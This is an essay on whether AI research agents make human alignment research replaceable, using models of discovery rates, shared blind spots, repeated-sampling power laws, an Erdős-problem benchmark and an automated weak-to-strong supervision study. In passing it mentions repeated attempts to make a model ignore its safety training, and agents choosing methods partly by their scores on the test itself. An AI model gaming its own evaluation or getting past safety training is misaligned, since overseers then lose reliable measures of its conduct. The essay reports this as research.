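# Automated AI research agents and the replaceability of human safety research

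## What does it mean for a safety result to be found anyway?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. An *alignment result* is a product of this research, such as a training method, a proof about how a class of systems will behave, a measurement of how often a model deceives its users, or a finding about what goes on inside a network.

For most of the field's history, people found every safety result. An *AI research agent* is an AI system that carries out research steps by itself, such as reading the literature, proposing ideas, running experiments and reporting the results. Each agent could also find safety results, and a developer can run a great many at once. This affects what a human researcher should work on, because the value of her finding a result depends partly on whether someone else would have found it, and how soon.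 If another group would have found it a month later, her work makes it available only a month earlier. The gain is much larger if nobody else would have found it for thirty years, especially if the harm it guards against would come before then.

Career advisers ask a similar question about jobs. Probably Good's *Counterfactual Impact* (2023) gives the example of a doctor who may save many lives, but whose colleagues would absorb some of her workload if she left, so she makes less difference than her list of patients suggests. Research doesn't fit this picture very well, because whether someone else would do the job is a separate question from whether someone else would find the result, and the result is what matters for safety. A laboratory can fill an empty post in a few months with someone just as able, and the new hire may never work on the problem that her predecessor would have solved.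 A researcher whom no employer could replace may spend two years on something that three other groups are about to publish.

### Sooner, or in time

Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. The discovery was enormously important to chemistry, but without Scheele, chemists would still have learned of it from Priestley two years later. Scheele's contribution is therefore worth about two years of knowing about oxygen. *Acceleration* is how much sooner a result is available because a particular researcher found it.

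Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a method for valuing research on the same idea. If nobody does a piece of work now, he argues, the usual consequence is that someone does it later, and only rarely that the problem stays unsolved for good. A solution pays out each time anyone uses it, so an earlier solution means a longer stream of benefits. Suppose that a field would solve a problem in year n, and that it spends R(n) on the problem in that year. One extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) years. If the benefit at stake is B(n) per year, the dollar earns B(n)/R(n), and averaging over the possible years of discovery, each with probability p(n), gives the expected value of the dollar:

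Σ p(n) · B(n) / R(n)

A second gain is that the money and people that would have finished the problem can now do something else. Cotton-Barratt thinks this will rarely change the estimate by more than a factor of two. He applies a simplified version to nuclear fusion, assuming $5 billion of spending a year, $1,000 billion of benefit a year, and an even chance of success by the time the world has put in a hundred times as many resources as it has so far. This gives about $22 of benefit per dollar, all of it from having fusion earlier.

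He also says this kind of calculation fails for breaking a cypher to read one message, when nobody expects to need the techniques again. If the message gives the date of an attack, breaking the cypher the day after the attack is useless. Some alignment results are like fusion, since a better way of testing models is useful every year that developers have it. Others are more like the cypher, since a method for detecting hidden goals does little good once a model with hidden goals has done its damage. The *deadline* of a result is the latest time it can arrive and still prevent the harm.

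A result is *found anyway*, then, if someone or something else would have found it in time to be useful had the given researcher not done so. The *counterfactual value* of her contribution is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. This has two parts:

counterfactual value = b · (expected acceleration before the deadline) + H · (chance that everyone else misses the deadline)

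Here b is the value of using the result for one year before the deadline, and H is the value of preventing the harm. The formula makes the optimistic assumption that a result prevents the harm if it is found by the deadline. In practice, developers also have to hear of the result, believe it and build it into their systems. If that takes a year, the result has to be found at least a year before the deadline.

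### A model with one rate

To put numbers in, one needs some idea of how quickly the rest of the field would get there. The *discovery rate*, written λ, is the expected number of times a year that a group of searchers would find a given result. Suppose that everyone except the actual finder has, between them, a rate of 0.1 a year. If the rate stays constant, the expected wait without the actual finder is 1/λ, or 10 years, and the chance that somebody else finds the result within t years is

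1 − e^(−λt)

For five years this is 1 − e^(−0.5), about 39%. If the deadline is five years away, there is a 61% chance that the result would have come too late without the person who found it. The rate of 0.1 and the other rates in this table are illustrative. The table keeps the five-year deadline and changes only the rate.

| Discovery rate of everyone else (per year) | Expected wait | Chance they find it within 5 years | Chance they miss the deadline | Expected acceleration before the deadline |
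|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 40 years | 12% | 88% | 4.7 years |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 39% | 61% | 3.9 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 92% | 8% | 1.8 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 99% | under 1% | 1.0 year |

The last column is (1 − e^(−λD))/λ, where D is the time to the deadline. It can never exceed D, however obscure the result.

The assumption of a constant rate needs justification, and Cotton-Barratt's essay offers one. If each doubling of the total effort on a problem has the same chance of solving it, and effort grows by a steady percentage each year, then every doubling takes the same number of years and the yearly chance of success stays constant. This is a reasonable default for a problem of unknown difficulty, but it poorly describes a result that depends on some prerequisite, such as a new kind of model to experiment on. In that case, the rate is zero until the prerequisite appears and may be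 very high afterward.

The model also treats everyone else's rate as independent of what the researcher does. Cotton-Barratt makes the same assumption about funders and says that it could fail in either direction. The researcher's work might draw other people in, in which case the rate without her would be lower than it now looks. Or others might be staying out because she is already there, and one of them would take up the problem if she left. She can't tell from the absence of other researchers alone how soon someone would replace her.

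### How often people find the same thing

Historians and sociologists have long collected evidence on this, mostly by listing cases in which people made the same discovery independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published about 150 such cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton called these cases multiples and wrote that the history of science records thousands of them. He also pointed out that people had been independently rediscovering this fact for centuries. A discovery that only one person makes is called a singleton.

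In a 1961 article quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that apparent singletons are the ones that need special explanation. One piece of evidence is that many discoveries by the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. Another, as the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts, is that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which makes sense if a singleton is usually a discovery that others would have made had the first finder not got there before them.

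If Merton is right, somebody would eventually find every alignment result. But he wrote that a discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others worked on it and failed. So they can't say how many scientists, and of what ability, must work on a problem before a solution is likely within a given time. If a funder cuts that number far enough, the discovery may stop being inevitable. Merton also thought that others would in time rediscover whatever a great scientist found, but that it would take a considerable number of them. In the model, a great scientist accounts for a large share of the field's total discovery rate, so the wait without them is correspondingly long.

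Lists of multiples can't show how common independent discovery is, because they don't come from a full count of ideas. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that come closer to one.

The oldest of them is Warren Hagstrom's spring 1966 survey of 1,947 academics. Of those who answered, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, and 16% more than once. 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy reasons that if people are on average halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%.

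Hill and Stein had much better data, from structural biology between 1999 and 2017. When researchers work out a protein's shape, they deposit their model in the Protein Data Bank, which typically keeps it confidential until publication. The bank therefore has a record of teams that finished the same work without knowing of each other. Hill and Stein found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. Painter and colleagues looked at evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and counted technical words that were new to the field and that later papers kept using. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this is too high, since one author could publish two papers with the same new word, and guesses that the true figure is again around 2 or 3%.

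Two other sources give much lower numbers. Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million papers for pairs that later authors habitually cite together, and found 10,927. That is about 0.03%, but only papers with enough citations could qualify, so it isn't really a rate. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected 1,329 decisions in US patent disputes over which of two applicants had invented something first, under rules in force until 2013. Compared with about 6.3 million successful applications, that is 0.02%, even if every dispute was a true case of independent invention.

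### What a rate of repeats implies

Suppose that there is a period in which people work on a question without hearing of each other's success, and that the number of people who find a given result in that period follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. (This is the usual distribution for counts of rare, independent events.) Then nobody finds a share e^(−m) of the results, and exactly one person finds a share m·e^(−m). Among the results that at least one person finds, the share with two or more finders is

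1 − m·e^(−m) / (1 − e^(−m))

If findable results have a mean of 0.05 finders each, or one finder for every twenty results, about 2.5% of the results that are found will have more than one finder. That is close to the repeat rate in Hagstrom's survey and the protein data, and it leaves about 95% of findable results unfound when the period ends. With a mean of one finder per result, about 42% of found results would have more than one finder, and 37% of all findable results would have none.

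If a researcher is one of many searchers and has found a result, the chance that somebody else has also found it is 1 − e^(−m), which is 4.9% at a mean of 0.05 and 63% at a mean of 1. These chances are higher than the shares of results with repeats because a result with two finders counts once in a list of results and twice in a list of finders. At low rates, they are about twice as high.

Clancy extends the estimate over twenty years. If a project takes one year, and the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 2 to 3% in that year and every year after, the chance that nobody else publishes it within twenty years is 54 to 67%. If the project takes two years, the same 2 to 3% applies to each two-year period, and the chance rises to 74 to 82%. The prospects are much worse if the result is needed within five years, because at 2 to 3% a year the chance that someone else finds it in time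 is only 10 to 14%.

This contradicts Merton less than it seems to. A result can be certain to be found within a few centuries and still be unlikely to be found within twenty years. Either timescale may do for most of science, but when a result is needed by a deadline, only the chance of finding it in time matters.

### Why repeats understate replaceability

Counting independent repeats of a discovery is a seriously flawed way to estimate replaceability, because once a discovery is out, people who could have made it themselves tend to read about it and work on something else. The count therefore covers only the period before the news spreads, and leaves out everyone who would have found the result a year or ten years later.

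How much is missing depends on how quickly news of a result spreads. With the same mean of 0.05, the few observed repeats are compatible with very different chances that someone else would find the result within twenty years. If news takes six months, 0.05 finders in six months is a rate of 0.1 a year, and the chance is 86%. If news takes two years, the rate is 0.025 a year and the chance is 39%.

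The best test of whether a result would be found anyway is a discovery that other people don't hear about. Patents provide a weak version of this test, because applications used to stay secret until the patent office granted them. When the American office began to disclose applications after 18 months, Lück and colleagues found that later applications infringing on pending ones fell by 5 to 15%, so hearing about an invention does stop some people from duplicating it. Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patents over a later decade were reinventions. He puts little weight on this estimate, because it leaves out everyone who searched the records and gave up, and may include people who copied an invention and tried to get it past the examiner.

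Wars are a better test because they limit contact between researchers on opposing sides. During the First World War, scientific journals reached the other side more than a year late, and Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85%. Paper titles from the two sides also became less similar each year until the war ended. The Cold War kept researchers apart for longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and nobody he asked in America could solve it. When Soviet mathematicians could finally talk freely to Americans, he asked one of them about it. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

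The low rates aren't only an effect of people stopping, because communities that couldn't read each other's work also failed to make the same discoveries for decades. But Clancy cautions that it is far from clear that the Soviet results, once they arrived, did much for the overall quality of American mathematics.

 That may be because the most important ideas had crossed the border anyway, or because both sides had found them.

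Other research supports the second explanation by showing that important questions attract more people. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only what a scientist could have known before starting, and found that proteins with higher predicted citations drew far more teams. The most crowded cluster of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

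An average repeat rate can obscure the difference between crowded and neglected questions. If 6 in every 100 found results came from crowded questions with a mean of one finder each, and the other 94 had no possible second finder, the overall repeat rate would still be about 2.5%. For the crowded case, Clancy uses a 10% yearly chance of discovery, close to the illustrative rate of 0.1 above, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years drops to 12%. He concludes that when everyone can see an idea will matter, there are plenty of other researchers who could find it if one doesn't. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are more easily missed, since few people are looking for them.

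### Looking for the discoveries that nobody else was near

In *Leading The Parade*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth looks for historical discoveries that would have come much later without the people who made them. He wants researchers to learn from those and ignore the ones where a famous scientist was only slightly ahead of others, as with calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed independently. Claude Shannon's information theory is his example of a discovery worth learning from. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the foundations about twenty years earlier, and no important new tool or data arrived in between, yet nobody else made significant progress towards Shannon's central ideas.

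A discovery likely had low counterfactual value if someone else found the same thing at about the same time, or if it followed soon after a prerequisite became available. A long gap between the prerequisites and the discovery suggests higher counterfactual value. Wentworth proposes making a large table of discoveries, estimating whether the absence of each would have delayed progress by months, years or decades, and sorting it. He had never seen anyone do this. When he tried GPT-4 on the task, it rated basically every discovery as not very counterfactual, usually with the same generic argument about multiple discovery.

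A reader's comment on *Leading the Parade* objected to the use of calculus as an example. Perhaps only about five people alive at the time could have invented it, so the fact that two did is weak evidence that a third was close. This seems right. If either Newton or Leibniz had been absent, the other would still have supplied calculus, so each man's counterfactual value is small. Yet losing both might have delayed calculus by decades. The individual value is still the relevant one for a researcher choosing a project, but a funder deciding whether to close a whole line of research needs the joint value, which can't be found by adding up the individual ones.

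Neglected discoveries show more clearly than famous ones how long a result would have taken someone else to find, because researchers who haven't heard that a problem is solved keep working on it. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance went largely unnoticed for more than thirty years, until other scientists found them again, so we can directly observe how long the rest of the field took. Mendel was decades ahead, but because his work was neglected, he accelerated genetics very little. Merton had this sort of case in mind when he defended duplicated effort, since a second discovery makes it more likely that anyone hears of the first.

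It is unclear how far these human rates carry over to alignment research, partly because they depend heavily on what counts as the same result. Another researcher may be almost certain to notice that models behave differently when they are being tested, but very unlikely to devise the particular measurement that persuades a developer to delay a release. The rates also reflect the habits of human researchers, who choose problems with their careers in mind and drop them when a rival publishes. An AI agent works on whatever its operator assigns, including questions that would do nothing for anyone's reputation, so it could find neglected results at a far higher rate than humans do. But the Poisson formula assumes that searchers succeed or fail independently. Copies of one model have all learned the same things, so a thousand of them might miss a result that five people with different training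 would have found.

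## How much do more agents raise the chance that a given result is found?

Take a human field that would find a certain alignment result at a rate of 0.1 a year, and add 10,000 AI research agents, each with a rate of 0.0001 a year. One such agent working alone would need 10,000 years on average, so each of them is a very poor searcher for this result. But if they succeed or fail independently, their rates add up to 1 a year, ten times the rate of the whole human field. The total is then 1.1, and the expected wait falls from 10 years to about 11 months. The chance of a discovery within five years rises from 39% to 99.6%. (These numbers are an illustration, as are all the rates and blind-spot probabilities below.)

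Now suppose that one more human joins the search, with a rate of 0.001 a year. She changes whether the result arrives by the deadline only if she finds it in time and everyone else misses it. With a deadline D years away, the chance of that is

(1 − e^(−hD)) · e^(−(λ + A)D)

where h is her own rate, λ is the rate of the other humans and A is the combined rate of the agents. The first factor is the chance that she finds the result by the deadline, which is about 0.5% over five years whether or not there are agents. The second is the chance that everyone else misses, which is 61% without the agents and 0.4% with them. So she used to raise the chance of discovery by about 0.003, and now raises it by about 0.00002. The agents have cut her contribution by a factor of nearly 150.

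Her expected acceleration falls somewhat less, because she can still find the result slightly before agents that were certain to find it in time. Without the agents, she brings the result forward by about three days on average, which is small because she probably won't be the one to find it. With them, she brings it forward by about seven hours, a fall by a factor of 11.

### When the agents all miss the same thing

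Adding up the agents' rates is valid only if the agents fail independently, and copies of one model may not. They may have a *shared blind spot*, which is a result that every copy of a model, or every similar model, fails to find no matter how many a developer runs.

Suppose there is a probability q that the result lies in the agents' shared blind spot. In that case their combined rate is 0, and otherwise it is A. The human's contribution to the chance of discovery becomes

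(1 − e^(−hD)) · e^(−λD) · [q + (1 − q) · e^(−AD)]

The terms before the square bracket equal 0.003, her contribution before there were any agents. The bracket is the probability that the agents all miss the result, either because they can't find it or because they could but happen not to by the deadline. If q is 50%, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0067, or about 0.503, which reduces her contribution to about 0.0015. That is a fall of half, compared with more than 99% under independence. About 99% of her remaining contribution comes from the blind-spot case.

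With enough agents, e^(−AD) becomes negligible and only q is left in the bracket, so a human's remaining value is roughly her former value multiplied by the probability of a blind spot. The table gives the share of her former contribution that remains after five years of search.

| Number of agents | No blind spot | 10% chance of a blind spot | 50% chance of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 65% | 80% |
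| 10,000 | 0.7% | 11% | 50% |
| 100,000 | about 0 | 10% | 50% |

Beyond 10,000 agents, adding more barely changes the chance that a result is found. With a 50% chance of a blind spot, the overall chance that somebody finds the result within five years is 69.5% with 10,000 agents and 69.7% with 100,000. Doubling the human field instead, from a rate of 0.1 to 0.2, would raise that chance to 81%. A funder who expects agents to be plentiful therefore has a reason to pay for searchers whose blind spots differ from the agents', even if those searchers are far slower.

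The derivation makes the generous assumption that humans are just as likely to find the result when it lies in the agents' blind spot as when it doesn't. Some results will be hard for everyone. If every human's rate of finding the result is only a tenth as high inside the blind spot, the human keeps about 14% of her former contribution rather than half.

If agents search for a result and fail to find it, that is evidence that they have a blind spot. If the chance of a blind spot starts at 50% and 10,000 agents search for a year without finding the result, the chance rises to 73%, because agents able to find it would probably have done so by then. After three years without the result, it is 95%. A human who takes up a question that agents have tried hard and failed to answer is therefore less likely to be duplicating their work, as long as she can find out that they did try.

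### Ten times the attempts, half the misses

Blind spots are an extreme case, and more often a result will just be very hard for an agent to find. The relevant evidence for these hard results comes from experiments that give a model many attempts at the same problems.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to thousands of answers from a model for each problem and measured coverage, the fraction of problems that at least one answer solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues to fix, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. The models are long out of date, but the way coverage grew with more attempts is still informative. If every issue had offered the same 15.9% chance, ten attempts would have solved 82% of them, and 250 would have solved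 all of them rather than 56%.

What Brown and colleagues found instead was close to a power law. The negative logarithm of coverage falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to some negative power. When coverage is high, that logarithm is nearly the same as the share of problems missed, so one can say roughly that misses follow a power law. If misses fall as attempts to the power −0.3, ten times the attempts halve them, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. Cutting them to a tenth would take more than 2,000 times the attempts. (The two SWE-bench figures imply an even slower decline, with a power of about −0.2.)

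If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that it fails k independent attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k, much faster than any power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains why the average failure rate over a set of problems can still follow a power law. The set can contain a long tail of problems on which p is tiny, and once the easy problems have been solved, the average depends on that tail. Hughes and colleagues had found the same kind of power law in repeated attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training.

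In a made-up set of problems, half have a 1 in 10 chance of being solved per attempt, a quarter 1 in 100, an eighth 1 in 1,000 and a sixteenth 1 in 10,000. The last sixteenth are in a blind spot and have no chance. The right-hand column shows what would happen if every problem had the average chance, about 5%.

| Attempts at each problem | Share missed, unequal difficulty | Share missed, equal difficulty |
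|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 58% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 17% | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 9% | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 6% | about 0 |

For the first few rows, each tenfold increase about halves the misses, although nothing in the set follows a power law by itself. The miss rate then levels off at 6%, because only the blind spot remains. Someone who saw only the first four rows could easily mistake the blind spot for part of the same tail and expect the next tenfold increase to halve the misses again.

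A researcher deciding whether to look for a result usually doesn't know which of these groups it belongs to. For her, the middle column gives the probability that the agents miss it, which replaces the bracket in the blind-spot formula. If the agents make 1,000 attempts, she keeps about 17% of her former contribution, most of it from results that agents could find in principle but rarely do. Even without any strict blind spot, unequal difficulty preserves a good deal of the value of human research that the simple model with 10,000 equal and independent agents would treat as lost.

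Real problem sets behave like this on a small scale. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an older test on 48 very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs. Four were the same, so the runs covered eight different problems in total. If each run had solved six problems at random, the two would have shared fewer than one on average and covered about eleven.

Coverage can overstate what agents have found, because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, even if nobody could pick that attempt out from the rest. Brown and colleagues point out that higher coverage directly improves performance in areas such as coding and formal proof, where a computer can check the answers. An alignment result that is one of 10,000 candidate findings, most of them wrong, hasn't usefully been found until someone recognises it.

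### Duplication in models of economic growth

Economists have had a related problem for much longer. In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of growth in which the number of new ideas a year is

δ · L^s · K^φ

L is the number of researchers, K is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent s, between 0 and 1, is the duplication parameter. If s is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. If s is lower, some of the added researchers duplicate work that others are doing at the same time. At s = 0.5, ten times as many researchers produce only about three times as many ideas.

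With s = 0.7, this discount makes the 10,000 agents equivalent to 631 agents who never overlap. Their combined rate falls from 1 to 0.063 a year, and the expected wait for the result rises from 11 months to about six years. With s = 0.5, they are equivalent to only 100 agents, and the wait is about nine years, only slightly shorter than for the human field alone. These figures extrapolate the formula from one agent to 10,000, and an exponent that fits a country's scientists may not fit copies of one model. Still, they show that the answer is more sensitive to s than to almost any other input.

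If agents merely repeat each other's work, their combined rate still grows slowly with their number, so a developer with enough computing power can eventually find the result. Better coordination would also help, for example by giving each agent a different approach to try. Neither more agents nor better coordination works on a true blind spot. Beyond alignment, the value of s also affects how quickly AI research could speed itself up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the closely related parallelizability of AI research "a critical and overlooked parameter" for whether and when a technological singularity happens.

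### Sixty-eight open problems

Estimating how coverage grows on real research requires a fixed list of unsolved problems and an accurate count of failures. Public claims about AI discoveries rarely include either. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao warned that people seldom report the failures, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. He was writing about the hundreds of questions left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which he said differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". This is the kind of spread that produces a power law. Tao also said that many of the easier problems had stayed open because nobody had seriously tried them.

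*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) supplies the missing denominator, the number of problems attempted. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's questions, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 questions that were open in August 2026. He chose ones he thought especially interesting and difficult, and whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The research organisation Epoch AI, where Tom Adamczewski works, ran the tests. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with up to 72 hours and $300 of computing, and has no human help or internet access.

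Five models took the test. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. (Astra's attempts really ran to about $550, because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices and Epoch AI metered them at an older model's. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300, which excluded a third one at $405.)

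Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. Across all attempts it solved 5 of the 68.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 | none |

The 14 successes covered only five of these 61 problems, whereas 14 successes spread at random would be expected to cover 12 or 13. Problems 74 and 126 were within Astra's reach, and mathematicians learned little from a second attempt at either that they hadn't learned from the first. Some of the repeat solutions did use a different argument. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the ten solutions to these two problems contain six distinct arguments, three for each.

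Spending also had diminishing returns. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three further solutions cost about $67,000 each. Spending eleven times as much raised coverage from 3% to 7%. In the power-law formula, this corresponds to an exponent of only about −0.13, although that estimate is unreliable because it is based on two points and five solved problems.

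The additional attempts also varied in both number and budget, so nobody can separate the effect of trying again from the effect of trying for longer. The 56 unsolved problems got about three completed attempts each, which is too few to show that Astra can't solve them. A problem that Astra could solve one time in five would remain unsolved after three attempts about half the time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes measuring how the number of solutions grows with the budget and with the number of attempts.

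### More attempts or a better model?

At a fixed budget, Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. That score alone can't rule out luck, but the repeated attempts make luck a poor explanation. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, while each of the other models tried both problems once and failed. If each of those eight failed attempts had a 50% chance of success, all eight would fail about once in 256 cases. The other models may have been closer to a solution than their scores show, since a model can find the right argument and still run out of money while writing it in Lean. An OpenAI model's proof settling a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

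How developers organise their agents seems to matter less than which model they use, at least for problems like these. The harness for FrontierMath Erdős lets a model delegate work to subagents and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom note that neither feature had made any difference to accuracy, compared with a basic agent, on an earlier benchmark of open conjectures. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to coordinate several agents searching in parallel, solved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. A simple agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean later solved the same nine, at a higher cost on the hardest, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). That comparison covers only problems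 AlphaProof Nexus had already solved, so it can't show whether the simple agent would have solved others.

On October 6, 2026, five weeks after the benchmark's launch, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems from a newer model that it hadn't made public. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, about 9%. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page listed 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures as solved by somebody, many of them in OpenAI's release. At least 12 of the 17 had gone unsolved in every attempt that Epoch AI reported in September.

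OpenAI doesn't seem to have got these results by making a huge number of attempts. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert that very roughly into $100 to $1,000, and conclude that OpenAI can't have used swarms of 10,000 agents again. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Astra's budget for each attempt had been of the same order of magnitude. This evidence suggests that changing the model helped much more than spending eleven times as much on the old one.

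That conclusion is tentative for several reasons. The claim about single agents comes from OpenAI, and MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat it as unverified until the company releases the model and others can replicate the work. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, including them raises the average per result to about eleven times the stated figure. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so most hadn't passed the test that Epoch AI applied to Astra. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

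The number of agents still mattered on the hardest problems. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, used a large swarm and reportedly cost millions of dollars. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the October release also included exceptions to the standard procedure, such as a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Plausibly, the quality of the model determines which problems it can solve, and more attempts then solve a few borderline ones at a steeply rising cost.

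The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, soon tested how well anyone can estimate these rates. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on November 20, 2026, which he had found by working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians have confirmed it with several proof checkers. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and had been showing it to colleagues for months. Mathematicians are still checking that draft. If his proof holds up, Claude's contribution brought the answer forward by perhaps a few months, and Masullo's contribution was even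 smaller. Nobody looking at the problem from outside in the summer of 2026 would have estimated the human rate to be nearly that high.

### Blind spots that last until the next model

In the blind-spot formula, running more agents raises only A, their combined rate. A better model can also lower q, and once agents are plentiful, the human's remaining value depends almost entirely on q. So for a researcher with a deadline five years away, q is the probability that every model released in that time will miss the result, which may be much lower than the probability that today's models miss it.

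The Erdős problems show how much these two probabilities can differ. In September 2026, a mathematician who saw that Astra had failed repeatedly on a problem might reasonably have taken it for a blind spot and started a year of work on it. For some of the 12 problems, the next model would have solved the problem first, within weeks. Her solution would have mattered only if it came before then, and only by making the result available a few weeks earlier. For the 51 conjectures still open at the end of October, her judgment would have been right so far.

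It is harder to say how quickly new models will close blind spots in alignment research. Mathematics is a favourable case because models can check their proofs in Lean and someone has already stated the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, which many mathematicians find harder. Safety researchers often start without a precise conjecture, and much of their contribution may be noticing that there is a question to ask. If agents fail to notice such questions because of how developers train them, the next model could easily fail in the same way, and the human contribution would stay valuable for much longer than it did on Erdős's problems.

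## Do many agents look in different places?

The value of running many copies of a model depends heavily on whether they search independently. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which two teams of agents worked on the same alignment problem. Each agent in one team got a different starting point, while the agents in the other team got no starting point.

The problem was *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the strong model trains on those labels. If the strong model copies the mistakes, it ends up no better than its teacher. But it may already be capable of doing better, and a good training method would bring out that capability.

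Researchers score a method by its *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

### Nine copies of Claude

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open Qwen models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23.

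Then they set nine agents to work, all running on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls such agents *automated alignment researchers*, or AARs. Each agent had its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with the correct labels removed. The agents could propose ideas, write code, train models and send predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. They posted findings to a shared forum and could download each other's code. After five days and 800 cumulative hours of work, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

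The human score is a weak baseline for original research because the two authors were tuning published methods rather than inventing new ones, and they had fewer hours than the agents. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, so they partly chose methods by their scores on the test itself. Still, they found several quite different ways to beat the human score of 0.23. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, trains the student only on examples whose labels fit the way the strong model groups similar examples. Wen and colleagues call this idea alien, and write that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

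The methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, the latter about double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on guesses the strong model made before any training, which were much poorer for code.

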